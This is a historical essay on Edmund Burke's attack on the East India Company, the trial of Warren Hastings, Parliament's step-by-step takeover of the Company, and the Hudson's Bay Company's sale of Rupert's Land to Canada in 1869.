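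To show that the abuse was great, Burke made three sweeping claims: the Company had sold every Indian ruler it had met, broken every treaty it had made and ruined everyone who had trusted it. For example, it stopped paying the Mughal emperor, who had granted it the diwani, the £260,000 a year it owed him, and sold two of his districts to the ruler of Oudh, a large state north-west of Bengal. It then hired out troops to the same ruler for £400,000 to conquer his neighbours, the Rohillas. By Burke's reckoning, Oudh's revenue then fell from more than £3 million a year to less than £1.3 million within four or five years, as the Company's troops and agents took over the country. In Bengal, the Company auctioned off the landed estates in 1772, soon after the famine, and old families had to bid against moneylenders and the servants of Englishmen.

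Burke thought the officials' way of life explained much of this. Earlier conquerors had settled in India and needed it to prosper, whereas the English sent out boys, "birds of prey and passage", who made a fortune and left. He also argued that the Company was bad at business. It had spent £50,000 to persuade seven members of its own board of trade to give up profits that their oaths already forbade.

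A single exception would disprove claims this sweeping, and Burke was not a neutral investigator. His kinsman William Burke had worked as an agent for the raja of Tanjore, whom the speech presents as one of the Company's victims. The Commons rejected Burke's accusation about the Rohillas when he repeated it in 1786. His evidence on Oudh is better, because much of it came from the Company's side. When Oudh's ruler asked for relief from the cost of the troops during a drought in 1779, the Company's representative at his court confirmed the distress. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, refused and wrote that in a dispute between him and the ruler "the strongest must decide".

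Burke spent little time arguing that the abuse was habitual because he thought his examples had already shown it. Examples chosen by a prosecutor cannot establish how often something happens, though his covered some twenty years and most of the Company's territory.

Burke put more effort into showing that the Company was incurable. The directors had regularly condemned their officials' crimes, so they could not plead ignorance, but they kept rewarding the men they condemned and abandoning those they praised. Hastings had stayed in power for fourteen years despite repeated censures. Burke traced this to the way the Company chose its directors. The stock that qualified a man to be a director paid about £160 a year, while a director's son might sell a single contract in Bengal for £40,000. Men who had made money in India therefore bought stock for the votes, and the officials in effect chose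 the directors who were supposed to control them.

A recent episode supported Burke's argument. In 1782 the Commons resolved that the directors should recall Hastings. The directors investigated from June to October and decided to remove him, though seven of them protested. The shareholders then ordered them to reverse the decision, without looking at any of the papers. Burke's opponents concluded only that Parliament should take power away from the shareholders and leave the directors in charge under strict rules. He replied that the shareholders would still elect the directors, and compared the plan to muzzling a wolf and making it guardian of the sheep.

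### Who can take the power back

Burke argued that all power over others must be used for their benefit, wherever that power came from. He said this held even for rulers who "seem to hold of no human creature", such as kings who claimed to rule by divine right. It would also apply to a firm that grew powerful without a charter. But this principle does not establish who has the authority to stop an abuse. For that, Burke relied on a narrower claim, that Parliament had granted the East India Company's power and could take it back. This second claim applies only when someone has granted the power.

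Burke's argument did not fit even the Company perfectly. Parliament had sanctioned its charter, but the emperor had given it the taxes of Bengal, and Burke himself described the emperor's grant as the title to "all that we hold in India". By the same reasoning, the emperor was entitled to take Bengal back when the Company stopped paying him, but he had no army able to do it. Burke could answer that Parliament had since passed Acts leaving the territory in the Company's hands, which made Parliament responsible for what happened there. That is a good argument that Parliament had a duty to intervene, but it is less convincing as proof that the Company's power came from Parliament.

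The comparison with a trust is also inexact. In English law the beneficiaries of a trust can go to court, and the court can replace a dishonest trustee, but the person who set up the trust cannot normally take the property back. Burke made Parliament both grantor and judge. The people of India, the supposed beneficiaries, had no vote in Parliament and no way to start proceedings there. The full title of Fox's main bill said it was for the benefit of "the Proprietors and the Public", meaning the shareholders and the British public. The companion bill dealt with the protection of Indians.

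### The charter as property

The Company replied that its charter was property. It had paid for its rights, investors had bought stock relying on them, and a government that could cancel them by a vote could cancel anybody's. Burke answered that there were no genuine investors left to injure, because people now bought the stock only for its voting rights. That is hard to believe, since the stock still paid 8 per cent. His better answer was that the Company had broken the bargain first. But a court usually settles disputes over breach of contract, and here one of the parties proposed to decide for itself. The law already had a procedure for forfeiting charters, called quo warranto, but Burke dismissed it as fit for quarrels over mayors and aldermen, not for the government of an empire.

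The United States Supreme Court took up a similar dispute in the Dartmouth College case of 1819. In 1816 New Hampshire had amended the college's royal charter of 1769, raising the number of trustees from twelve to twenty-one and adding a board of overseers with power to control them. The college split into two institutions, each with its own students and teachers (*What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About*, 2021), and the old trustees sued.

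In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trustees of Dartmouth College v Woodward*, the lawyers defending New Hampshire's law argued much as Burke had. They said that the trustees gained nothing personally from their powers and held them for the people's use. A charter of that kind, they argued, was a contract the people had made with themselves and could change. Joseph Hopkinson replied for the college that every grant implies a promise not to take back what was granted. He also objected that the state wanted to cancel its side of the bargain while keeping what it had received in return.

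The old trustees won in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. Chief Justice Marshall reasoned that a government charters a corporation because it expects some benefit to the public, and that this benefit is all the government is owed in return, so it cannot later demand control as well. Burke instead saw the benefit as a duty that lasts as long as the power does. Levy, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*, notes that the Court extended the ruling to all private corporations and has never overruled it.

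Yet Marshall left an exception that would have covered most of what Burke wanted. If a charter is "a grant of political power", or sets up an institution to help run the government, the legislature may change it as it sees fit. Dartmouth College was protected because private donors had paid for it and teaching was not a government office. Under the same test, a legislature could have changed the East India Company's powers over its army, courts and taxes, but the Company's trade monopoly would probably have been protected as a contract. In Britain the question was political, since no court could strike down an Act of Parliament.

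### Smith's case against merchant rulers

Adam Smith's verdict was harsher and did not depend on evidence of abuse. He called the government of an exclusive company of merchants "the worst of all governments for any country whatever", a line that *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies* (Donoghue, 2024) places at the centre of his attack on the Company. Smith objected to putting trade and government in the same hands. A ruler who lives on taxes wants the country to grow rich, while a monopolist wants to buy its produce as cheaply as possible and may gain by holding down the quantity. Smith expected the merchant's interest to win, and said he blamed the system, not the character of the men in it.

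Burke declined to argue this way. He said he felt an "insuperable reluctance" to destroy any established government on the strength of a theory, and that he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen and statesmen who thought like pedlars. Collins (2019), in *The Limits of Mercantile Administration*, concludes that Smith wanted the charter ended while Burke hoped to preserve it, and explains the difference partly by Burke's respect for long-established institutions. Burke did want to take the government of India away from the Company, but Fox's bill would have left the corporation, its shareholders and its monopoly in existence. In Donoghue's reading, Smith would also have let the Company survive. He wanted to abolish its monopoly and have Parliament supervise it closely as it governed.

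The disagreement matters most for when a legislature can intervene. On Smith's view, it could have acted in 1765, as soon as a trading monopoly acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Burke's conditions require harm that is both great and habitual, so they were not met until after a famine and some twenty years of misgovernment. But Smith's rule, unlike Burke's, would also condemn a company that governed well. The two come closest on whether the Company could be reformed, because there Burke also argued from incentives. He thought any officials with fortunes to protect would buy the votes that protected them.

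### The defeat of Fox's bill

The Commons passed the bill on 8 December 1783 by 208 votes to 102. Few of its opponents defended the Company's record. They objected that the seven commissioners, all political allies of Fox, would control every appointment in India for four years, whichever party was in office. Burke replied that the power to appoint officials mattered less than the power to protect them afterwards. He argued that a man who came home with half a million pounds and a guilty conscience would do whatever a minister asked, and that the bill would end that influence.

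George III disliked Fox and saw a chance to get rid of him. He let Earl Temple tell the Lords that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy. On 17 December they rejected it by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the government the next day. The new prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, won the election of 1784 and passed his own India Act, which left the directors in place under government supervision. Burke had warned that under any such arrangement, either the directors would be reduced to clerks or the minister would leave everything to them.

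### The charges against Hastings

After failing to remove the Company from government, Burke tried to punish Hastings, who had run it. Hastings came home in 1785, and the following year Burke asked the Commons to impeach him, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The Commons rejected the Rohilla charge by 119 votes to 67, but then Pitt unexpectedly supported the charge over Benares, and it passed by 119 to 79. In May 1787 the Commons impeached Hastings on twenty articles, but the prosecutors eventually pursued only a few.

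The Benares charge concerned Chait Singh, a raja who paid the Company a fixed annual tribute. From 1778 Hastings demanded an extra £50,000 a year from him for the war with France, and later also cavalry. When the raja delayed, Hastings decided to fine him £500,000 and went to Benares in 1781 to arrest him, which set off a revolt. Company troops then besieged a fort held by the raja's family and divided about £200,000 in plunder among themselves, so the Company got nothing. Pitt accepted that Hastings could ask for extra money but thought the fine was grossly disproportionate.

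Another article accused Hastings of pressing the ruler of Oudh to pay his debts to the Company by seizing the treasure and lands of his mother and grandmother, the begums. The Company had earlier guaranteed the begums' property. The prosecutors also charged Hastings with taking bribes and with awarding overpriced contracts to buy support.

### Whether anyone can hold arbitrary power

In his defence to the Commons, Hastings had argued from Mughal law. The ruler of Oudh had ceded the sovereignty of Benares to the Company in 1775. If the word "sovereignty" meant anything, Hastings said, it meant the rights that Mughal custom gave a sovereign, not those in some British Act of Parliament. Under that custom, he argued, a ruler could demand what he needed from a subordinate and punish him for refusing. Hastings also pleaded necessity. The Company was at war on several fronts, its treasury was empty,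 and he had kept British India intact while Britain was losing America.

Burke opened the prosecution in February 1788 by arguing that the Company, the king and Parliament had no arbitrary power to give Hastings, because it was something that "neither any man can hold nor any man can give". He held that rulers and subjects alike were under a moral law older than any government, and that neither conquest nor treaty could release anyone from it. He said this law was the same everywhere, and mocked the idea of a "geographical morality" by which acts that were crimes in Europe became innocent in Asia.

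Here Burke relied on the broad claim of 1783 without the narrow one. If nobody can hold arbitrary power, it makes no difference whether Hastings got his authority from Parliament or from a Mughal prince. But the Lords were sitting as a court, and to convict Hastings they needed a rule he had broken. Burke therefore also disputed Hastings's account of Asian law. He argued that even the Ottoman sultan was bound by Islamic law, could not take his subjects' lives or property at will, and risked being deposed if he broke that law. In his closing speech of 1794, Burke added that Hastings was bound by the laws and customs of the country he governed and by the orders of the Company that employed him.

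Burke objected to Hastings's plea of necessity on practical as well as moral grounds. He argued that Hastings had foreseen that his methods would cause corruption, then used that corruption to justify using them further. This is a fair objection to a permanent system of extraordinary demands, but it is weaker against a single demand in wartime, which is how Pitt saw the first payments from Chait Singh.

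### A seven-year trial

The trial began in Westminster Hall on 13 February 1788 and was at first a fashionable event. It moved slowly because the Lords heard it only on some days while Parliament was in session. Burke did not open the bribery charge until April 1789, more than ten months after Richard Brinsley Sheridan began summing up the case on the begums.

The two sides disagreed about what sort of court was trying Hastings. Burke and the other prosecutors wanted to argue and decide one article of impeachment at a time, but the Lords insisted on hearing the whole prosecution before the defence began. The prosecutors also wanted the Lords to follow Parliament's looser customs on evidence, but the Lords repeatedly consulted the judges, who applied the rules of the ordinary courts and excluded much of what Burke offered. In a report of 1794, Burke complained that an official who had governed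 millions of people six months' sail away could hardly be held to account under rules designed for common crimes in England. Hastings's lawyers could answer that a man accused of a crime is entitled to ordinary rules, particularly when his accusers are politicians.

Burke also damaged his own case. In the bribery speech he said that Hastings had murdered Nandakumar, an Indian official who was accusing Hastings of corruption when a British court had him hanged for forgery. The Commons formally censured Burke for this, though he had said nearly the same thing there in 1783 without penalty. By 1794 public sympathy had moved to Hastings, and Lord Cornwallis, who had succeeded him in India, testified in his favour.

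On 23 April 1795 the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge. Only twenty-nine peers voted, and no charge received more than six guilty votes. They gave no written judgment, so they neither accepted nor rejected Burke's doctrine on arbitrary power. Hastings had spent about £71,000 on his defence, and the Company granted him £4,000 a year.

The most natural reading is that accountability failed. Nobody compensated the begums or Chait Singh, the Company rewarded the man Parliament had accused, and the trial took so long that its outcome hardly mattered to anyone governing India. An impeachment also tests the guilt of one person, whereas Burke had argued in 1783 that the fault lay in the Company's constitution. He took the result badly. According to Open magazine, he had told the minister Henry Dundas in 1792 that India had been by far the greatest labour of his life.

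The other reading is that the trial served as a warning to later officials. A governor-general had to answer before Parliament, in public and over several years, for what he had done to people who were not British and could not vote. Later officials knew they could be tried too, and that even an acquittal had cost Hastings £71,000. But the trial does not explain all of the improvement in officials' behaviour. Pitt's Act preceded it, and Cornwallis was raising salaries and cutting private trade in Bengal while it went on. The trial was also a flawed deterrent, because an honest governor would have faced the same expense and delay.

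## How Parliament took over the East India Company, 1784 to 1874

Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers final authority over how the East India Company governed, but let the Company keep its trade, its territory and its right to choose officials. Parliament took these away over the next ninety years, mostly through Acts that Ilbert sets out in order in *The Government of India*.

| Year of effect | What the Company lost | What it kept |
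|---|---|---|
| 1784 | The final say on war, government and revenue | Trade monopoly, territory, appointments |
| 1793 | Very little | Everything else, for twenty years |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The China and tea monopolies; territory for twenty years |
| 1833 | All its trade | The government of India for twenty years |
| 1853 | Civil service appointments, a third of its directors' seats and its fixed term | The government of India until Parliament decided otherwise |
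| 1858 | Territory, government and armed forces | A guaranteed dividend |
| 1874 | The dividend and its legal existence | Nothing |

### The Board of Control

Under the 1784 Act the king appointed six commissioners, soon known as the Board of Control. They were the Chancellor of the Exchequer, a secretary of state and four other privy councillors. The Board could "superintend, direct, and control" everything to do with government and revenue in India, and did so mainly by editing the Company's letters.

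*The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (Chandra, 1932) describes how the Board reviewed the directors' dispatches to India. The directors submitted each draft to the Board, which had fourteen days to approve it or return it with changes and reasons. The directors then had to send the amended version under their own names. If the Board wanted a new dispatch, it asked the directors for one, and after fourteen days it could write the dispatch itself. On war and peace, it could give secret orders to a committee of three directors, who forwarded them without telling the other twenty-one. The Board had no control over purely commercial letters.

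Fourteen days was too short to review bulky dispatches, so the Company and the Board added an informal stage. The Company's chairman sent over an early draft, the Board marked its corrections in red ink, and the chairman revised the text before submitting it officially. Chandra found heavy corrections in drafts from the first four or five years and very few in later ones. He thinks the Board lost interest after making some reforms, though the directors may also have learned what the Board would accept.

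Burke had warned that such a system would make the directors either clerks or masters, and they became something of both. The Board left much routine business to them, but in 1813 it made them sign a dispatch celebrating the opening of the India trade, which they had opposed. They complained that this served "only to humiliate and degrade them".

The shareholders lost the power to overturn any decision of the directors that the Board had approved. The directors kept their right to appoint officials, because Pitt had attacked Fox's bill for giving that right to ministers. The power to make appointments was the real reward of a directorship, which paid only £300 a year. Pitt had also negotiated his plan with the Company in advance, and he defended it as "a choice of inconveniences".

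### Why conquest continued

Parliament declared in the same Act that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The governor-general needed permission from London to start a war, unless an enemy had already attacked or was preparing to. Yet the Company fought Mysore from 1789 to 1792 and conquered it in 1799. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, also annexed the Carnatic in the south-east, took a large part of Oudh and went to war with the Marathas.

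Distance was one reason. An exchange of letters still took up to a year by Chandra's estimate, and the exception for an enemy's preparations let the governor-general decide in the meantime whether a war was defensive. In 1802 Wellesley signed the Treaty of Bassein, which put the nominal head of the Maratha confederacy under the Company's protection and gave the Company control of his foreign affairs. The other Maratha leaders were unlikely to accept this, and war followed in 1803. An order to modify the treaty and bring the war to a quick end was sent from London in 1804, but even then it left the final decisions to the government in India.

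Ministers also declined to act once they knew the facts, so delay cannot be the whole explanation. The directors drafted a dispatch condemning the Treaty of Bassein as a breach of the law. Lord Castlereagh, the president of the Board of Control, suppressed the dispatch, although his own 1804 memorandum also called the treaty unlawful. The Crown could have recalled Wellesley at any time. Chandra concludes that the directors wanted to recall him, whereas the Board protested but let him stay.

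Successful conquests were also popular. In May 1804 Parliament thanked Wellesley and the army for the Maratha campaign without discussing whether the war had been justified. Even the Company objected to only some conquests. After the conquest of Mysore its shareholders granted Wellesley £5,000 a year for twenty years, and the directors were pleased to get the Carnatic. They condemned the treaty that took land from Oudh, but the Board approved it, and the Company's chairman had to sign the approval while recording his dissent. Dual control therefore let the directors object but left the decision to ministers, who had little reason to give back territory the Company had already won.

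### How expiring charters gave Parliament leverage

In 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for twenty years, and it did so again in 1813 and 1833. Because the privileges expired, the Company had to get a law passed to keep them, whereas under a permanent charter its opponents would have had to pass a law to take them away.

The renewal of 1793 shows that an expiry date achieves little by itself. Pitt was at the height of his power, his friend Henry Dundas ran the Board of Control, and war with France had just begun. The bill passed without serious opposition. Parliament let the Company raise its dividend to 10 per cent and in return asked for £500,000 a year out of any surplus, but Ilbert says no surplus ever appeared. Parliament also began to pay the Board's members and staff out of Indian revenue.

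By 1813 the Company was weaker and had determined opponents. Wellesley's wars had put it in financial trouble, and a Commons committee had been investigating it since 1808. Napoleon had closed the ports of Europe to British merchants, who demanded access to Asia instead. At the end of 1811 Lord Melville, Dundas's son and successor at the Board, told the directors that ministers would not support renewing the Company's charter unless private ships and goods could enter the India trade.

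The directors replied that profits from trade paid for the government of India, so Parliament could not take away the profits without ruining the government. But the way they kept their accounts left it doubtful whether the trade made any profit. Ministers answered the argument by letting the Company keep its tea monopoly, which both sides accepted as its main source of commercial profit. The directors next warned that a flood of European adventurers would mistreat Indians. They brought the elderly Warren Hastings, whom the Commons had impeached twenty-six years earlier, to say so before the House, and members stood in his honour.

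The two sides compromised. Parliament opened the India trade to all British subjects but required Europeans to get a licence to live there. It also made the Company keep separate accounts for trade and government. The Act declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territory, an issue Lord North had avoided forty years earlier.

Marcuzzi and Terzi cite these renewals as a model for controlling a dominant firm and contrast them with control by an outside regulator, but from 1784 the Company was subject to both. Renewal worked best on trade, where rival merchants had clear demands and allies in Parliament. The two largest transfers of political power happened outside the renewals, in 1784 after a financial and military crisis and in 1858 after a rebellion.

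### The end of trade and the terms for shareholders

When the charter came up for renewal again in 1833, the Reform Act had just given Manchester and other industrial towns their own members of Parliament, and merchants wanted the China trade opened too. Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopolies and told it to close its commercial business. The Company would govern India for another twenty years, holding the territory "in trust for His Majesty". Burke had argued that such power was held in trust for the people it governed, but Parliament named the king as the beneficiary.

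The shareholders no longer owned a business that could earn a profit, so Parliament guaranteed them an income:

- They would receive 10½ per cent a year on the Company's £6 million of stock, which came to £630,000.
- Parliament could later end the payments by redeeming the stock at £200 for every £100.
- The Company would put £2 million into a fund, to grow at compound interest until it reached the £12 million needed for redemption.

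Parliament charged the dividend to the revenues of India, along with all the Company's debts. The payments ran for forty years, so Indian revenue supplied about £25 million in dividends. Someone who held £100 of stock throughout received £420 in dividends and was then entitled to another £200 when the stock was redeemed. In exchange, the shareholders gave up a trading business, and the Company itself provided the first £2 million for the redemption. But Indian taxpayers, who had not been asked to agree, now guaranteed an income that had once been partly subject to the risks of trade.

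### From the last charter to the Crown

In 1853 Parliament renewed the Company's powers without a fixed term, so it could end them whenever it chose. It cut the number of directors from twenty-four to eighteen and let the Crown appoint six of them. It also took away the directors' control of appointments to the senior civil service, which the Board of Control then opened to competitive examination. An Act of 1833 had promised that no Indian would be barred from office by religion, birthplace, descent or colour, but candidates had to sit the examination in London, which put it out of reach of nearly all Indians.

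In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. One of its centres was Oudh, which the Company had finished annexing the year before. Ilbert says the rebellion "gave the death-blow" to double government. Ministers shared the blame, since they had controlled policy in India from 1784, but Parliament removed only the Company from government. Lord Palmerston's government introduced a bill to do this in February 1858, and the House gave it a large majority at second reading despite the Company's petition, drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials.

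Palmerston then lost office over another matter. His successors proposed a council for India partly elected by the citizens of Manchester and other British towns and by holders of East India stock. MPs laughed at the plan, and the government dropped it. In August, Parliament passed *An Act for the better Government of India*, which transferred the Company's territory and powers to the Crown and put a new secretary of state in charge.

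A council of fifteen advised the secretary of state. The Company's directors chose seven of the first members from present and former directors, and the Crown chose the other eight. Most had to have spent at least ten years in India. On most matters he could overrule the council if he recorded his reasons, and he could send secret orders without consulting it. Most of the staff also came from the Company and the Board of Control, so the new titles make the change in London look larger than it was.

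The Company survived for another sixteen years but did little more than pay its shareholders. Hansard records that in March 1873 the Commons ordered the Speaker to give notice that Parliament would redeem the dividend on 30 April 1874. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the payments on that date, let the secretary of state offer shareholders other securities in exchange, and provided for the Company's dissolution.

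### Who gained

Private merchants gained the trade, and shareholders gained a safe income and, later, twice the face value of their stock. Ministers gained direct control of an empire whose costs fell mostly on its own taxpayers. Parliament said in 1858 that Indian revenue should be spent only on the government of India, but it counted the salaries of the secretary of state and his deputies in London as a cost of that government. The fifteen council members were each paid £1,200 a year from the same revenue.

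Indians gained some legal protection. The Crown's officials answered to a minister who answered to Parliament, so it was clearer who was responsible than under dual control. But Indians could not vote for Parliament, and the 1858 Act gave them no part in choosing the council. Their lack of representation was also why the charter renewals had done so little for them. British merchants had won access to trade, and missionaries easier entry to India, because both had supporters in the Commons who could withhold their votes.

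Many of the Company's European soldiers denied that Parliament could hand them over to the Crown like property, without their consent, and demanded a payment for enlisting again. The government refused to pay but let them take their discharge, a choice it did not offer the Company's Indian subjects.

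## The Hudson's Bay Company and the sale of its territory to Canada

The Hudson's Bay Company received powers much like the East India Company's, over a territory far larger than Bengal. It hardly used these powers for most of its history and sold them in 1869.

### The charter of 1670

The Hudson's Bay Company's charter, dated 2 May 1670, names eighteen founders, headed by Prince Rupert, a cousin of Charles II. They had paid for an expedition to Hudson Bay to look for furs, minerals and a sea route to the Pacific. The king made their company "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the lands around the bay and its connected waters, which he named Rupert's Land. The Company owed him allegiance and a rent of two elks and two black beavers, payable only when the monarch visited the territory.

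The Hudson's Bay Company could make laws, build forts, try civil and criminal cases among the people living under it, and make war or peace with non-Christian peoples. It had a monopoly on trade with all the inhabitants. It could arrest any English subject who came without its permission and send him home, and the king promised not to license a rival unless the Company agreed. He granted these rights permanently, so Parliament never had the regular chances to bargain that it got when the East India Company's privileges expired.

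The grant excluded land that the subjects of any "Christian Prince or State" already possessed. It made no such exception for the Cree and other peoples who lived there, and nobody asked for their consent. Bickis (2026), *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum*, quotes Ovide Mercredi, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations: "our lands were not empty, our nations were here." Estimates of the granted area range from about a third of present-day Canada, in Bickis, to 40 per cent, in Moore (2026), *The HBC Charter Comes Home*.

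### Why Rupert's Land was not another Bengal

According to Moore, for about 150 years the Company raised no army, fought no war against Indigenous peoples and brought in few settlers. The difference from Bengal came mostly from how each company made money. Bengal had millions of farmers and an existing tax system that a company with soldiers could take over. Around Hudson Bay, the Company's income depended on hunters who chose to bring furs to its posts, and a war would have driven the hunters away.

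The hunters could also compare the Company's prices with those of traders from Montreal, so Moore calls the monopoly "a dead letter". The Company stayed close to the shore for a century or more. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, told the UK Parliament in July 1858 that the Company had "dragged on a feeble and inert existence" for 150 years. He wanted to weaken its legal claims, but Moore's account supports him on this point.

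### The merger of 1821

After Britain took Canada from France in 1763, merchants in Montreal pushed west and formed the North West Company, which built trading posts deep inland. Its rivalry with the Hudson's Bay Company turned violent after 1812, when Lord Selkirk, a large Hudson's Bay shareholder, founded a colony on the Red River in what is now Manitoba. The colony threatened the food supplies of the North West Company's canoe crews. Viscount Bury, a critic of the Hudson's Bay Company, told the Commons in 1858 that Selkirk had intended this, although Selkirk had promoted the colony as a home for poor Scots.

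In June 1816, men allied with the North West Company killed the colony's governor and about twenty others at Seven Oaks. Selkirk hired disbanded soldiers and seized Fort William, his rivals' depot on Lake Superior, which was outside the Hudson's Bay Company's territory. According to Bury, Selkirk also imprisoned the sheriff who came to collect a fine from him.

The British government wanted the fighting to stop and encouraged the companies to merge. Edward Ellice, a merchant and MP with interests in the North West Company, helped arrange the merger in 1821. Bury said Ellice had warned the Hudson's Bay Company that its charter would not survive a challenge in court, and had proposed that the two firms trade under it together. The merger removed the opponent with the most money and the strongest motive to bring such a challenge.

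Parliament passed an Act to regulate the fur trade, and in December the king granted the merged company "the exclusive trade with the Indians of North America", as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum relative to the origin and privileges of the Hudson’s Bay Company* records. This licence covered British territory outside Rupert's Land and the settled colonies. In return, the Company had to bring its employees to justice and propose rules to limit the sale of alcohol to Indigenous people. Unlike the charter, the licence had a fixed term. The Crown renewed it in 1838, with expiry due in 1859.

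The Company now had market power, which Moore says its governor, George Simpson, used "ruthlessly" to set prices. Gladstone credited the flourishing monopoly to Ellice rather than Charles II. Charles's charter had given the Company a legal claim to the trade, but the Company gained control of it by absorbing its competitor.

In the 1858 debate, Bury objected that hunters had to sell their furs to the Company, which also supplied their ammunition and so had power over their lives. Henry Labouchere, who had been colonial secretary until early that year, defended the monopoly. He argued that rival traders would hunt the animals to extinction and that the Indigenous population would probably perish with them. He also argued that the Company had kept the peace better than the Americans had across the border. Labouchere had a good argument for limiting the hunt, but doing so did not require a single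 buyer who could set the price.

### How the Company lost control

By the 1840s most people in the Red River colony were Métis, a people with their own culture who descended from Indigenous women and European fur traders. Many Métis traded furs in defiance of the Company's monopoly. In 1849 the Company prosecuted one of them, Pierre-Guillaume Sayer, in the local court. The jury found him guilty of illegal trading, but the court did not punish him. An armed crowd outside fired into the air to celebrate, and Sayer told them, "Le commerce est libre!" ("Trade is free!").

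The armed crowd seems a better explanation for why the Company stopped trying to enforce its monopoly at Red River than Moore's view that it no longer had the will to defend the charter and, after the merger, no longer needed it. The Company had brought the prosecution, so it presumably still wanted to enforce the monopoly. Elsewhere, it kept its commercial advantage because few competitors could match its network of posts.

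That same year the Commons asked the Crown to test the Company's rights by legal means. Gladstone, who had moved the request, wanted a lawsuit. Instead, the colonial secretary, Earl Grey, obtained a statement from the Company and referred it to the government's lawyers, who saw no reason to question the charter. Grey then told Alexander Isbister, a critic of the Company who was working his way through university, that he could bring a case at his own expense.

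The Company's licence was due to expire, and it asked for an early decision on renewal. This led ministers to decide in December 1856 to put its whole position before a Commons committee, as the correspondence in the Colonial Office's *Hudson's Bay Company* shows. Simpson told the committee in 1857 that the territory was too cold for settlers. A member then read out passages from Simpson's own book praising the farmland. Gladstone, who sat on the committee, said Simpson "entirely failed" to reconcile the book with his testimony.

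In 1858 the government created the colony of British Columbia on land covered by the licence. Labouchere pointed out that the government didn't need the Company's permission, because the Crown had kept the right to found colonies there. The rest of the licence expired the following year. Rupert's Land was harder to recover because the Company claimed to own it.

In 1863 a London finance house, the International Financial Society, bought out most of the Company's shareholders and resold the shares to new investors. The new directors promised to open suitable land to settlement and to help build a telegraph across the continent. Their governor, Sir Edmund Head, had forwarded Canadian ministers' complaints about the Company's title in 1857, when he was governor-general of Canada. The fur trade had required wilderness, but the new owners could profit from selling land to farmers, so they had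 less reason to resist a transfer and more reason to demand a high price. Canada's ministers objected to the Company's claims over "a vast region not included in their original charter" in a minute that was later put before the Legislative Council of the Province of Canada.

### Why Canada paid for disputed rights

Critics had several arguments against the charter. Bury said that France had already claimed much of the territory in 1670, so the king's exception for land held by Christian states excluded it from the grant. Others pointed to an Act of 1690 that had confirmed the charter for only seven years, which suggested that the Company's rights depended on Parliament and had ended with the Act. Gladstone doubted that a grant of lands near the bay could reach the Rocky Mountains. Bury also cited the Statute of Monopolies, passed under James I, but that argument was weak because the statute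 exempted company charters.

In 1857, however, the government's lawyers advised the Crown not to attack the charter's general validity, and they thought the Company validly owned the land. One of them said it would be tyrannical to bring a quo warranto action against such an old charter. After talking to other leading lawyers, Labouchere concluded that the land grant was valid but that the king had exceeded his powers in granting the trade monopoly. He saw little practical value in the distinction, because a company that owned the land could keep rival traders off it anyway.

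A lawsuit would therefore have been slow and uncertain, and Canada was in a hurry. Its ministers had warned in 1857 that Minnesota was filling up, and J. A. Roebuck, the MP who opened the 1858 debate, expected American settlers to cross the border next. This complicates Marcuzzi and Terzi's argument that international rivalry makes governments leave dominant firms alone. Britain tolerated the Company for years, partly because Britain had no administration of its own in the north. But rivalry with the United States became a reason to remove the Company, because a fur company that kept settlers out did little to hold the prairies.

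Roebuck argued that Parliament should buy the Company's rights if they were valid and evict it if they were not. He did not accuse the Company of abuse, so Burke's case for revoking a charter over misconduct did not apply. Gladstone wanted the rights tested in law, but he also wanted the Company's investors treated generously.

Canada became a self-governing dominion in 1867 and asked Britain for the territory. British ministers replied that they could not hand over powers of government covered by the charter without a new Act of Parliament, which followed in 1868. Two Canadian ministers, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, then negotiated terms in London. The Company signed the Deed of Surrender, printed in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, on 19 November 1869. The main terms were:

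- Canada would pay the Company £300,000.
- The Company would keep its trading posts and could choose land beside them, up to 50,000 acres in all.
- For fifty years it could claim up to one-twentieth of the land laid out for settlement in the "fertile belt", the country between the American border and the North Saskatchewan River.
- It could go on trading, and Canada would not single it out for extra taxes.
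- Canada would deal with any Indigenous claims to compensation for land needed by settlers.

The company's land share eventually came to about seven million acres and was probably worth more than the cash. Britain agreed to guarantee a loan for the £300,000, according to the Canadian Parliament's resolutions, reproduced by Department of Justice Canada. This guarantee made the purchase easier to finance.

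The deed avoided the legal dispute by transferring every right "granted or purported to be granted" in 1670. Canada was paying to end a rival claim without conceding that the claim was valid. The Company was under political pressure, and Marcuzzi and Terzi say that it "was eventually forced to sell", but it also bargained well and no longer wanted the expense of governing.

### The Red River Resistance

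Nobody had consulted the roughly 12,000 people at Red River, most of them Métis. In the autumn of 1869 Canada sent surveyors and then McDougall, who had helped negotiate the purchase, as lieutenant-governor. That December the British government told its law officers that an armed force had stopped him on the way. The Métis, led by Louis Riel, occupied the Company's headquarters at Upper Fort Garry and formed a provisional government. Canada refused to complete the transfer until the territory was peaceful.

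The delay left it unclear who was in charge. The Company had signed the deed, but the Crown had not accepted it, so the Company still had the legal right to govern under its charter, though it could not restore order. In the spring of 1870 the colonial secretary asked the law officers whether the Queen or the Company could appoint a governor in the meantime, and whether the Queen could send troops independently of the Company's officials.

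Canada negotiated with delegates from Red River and passed the Manitoba Act in May 1870. The Act made the settlement and its surroundings a province with its own legislature, protected the French language and set aside 1.4 million acres for Métis children. According to the Manitoba Museum, the Act took effect on 15 July, the same day as the transfer of Rupert's Land. Troops arrived in August, and Riel fled. Canada distributed the land so slowly and badly that in 2013 its Supreme Court ruled that the government had failed to meet its constitutional obligation to the Métis.

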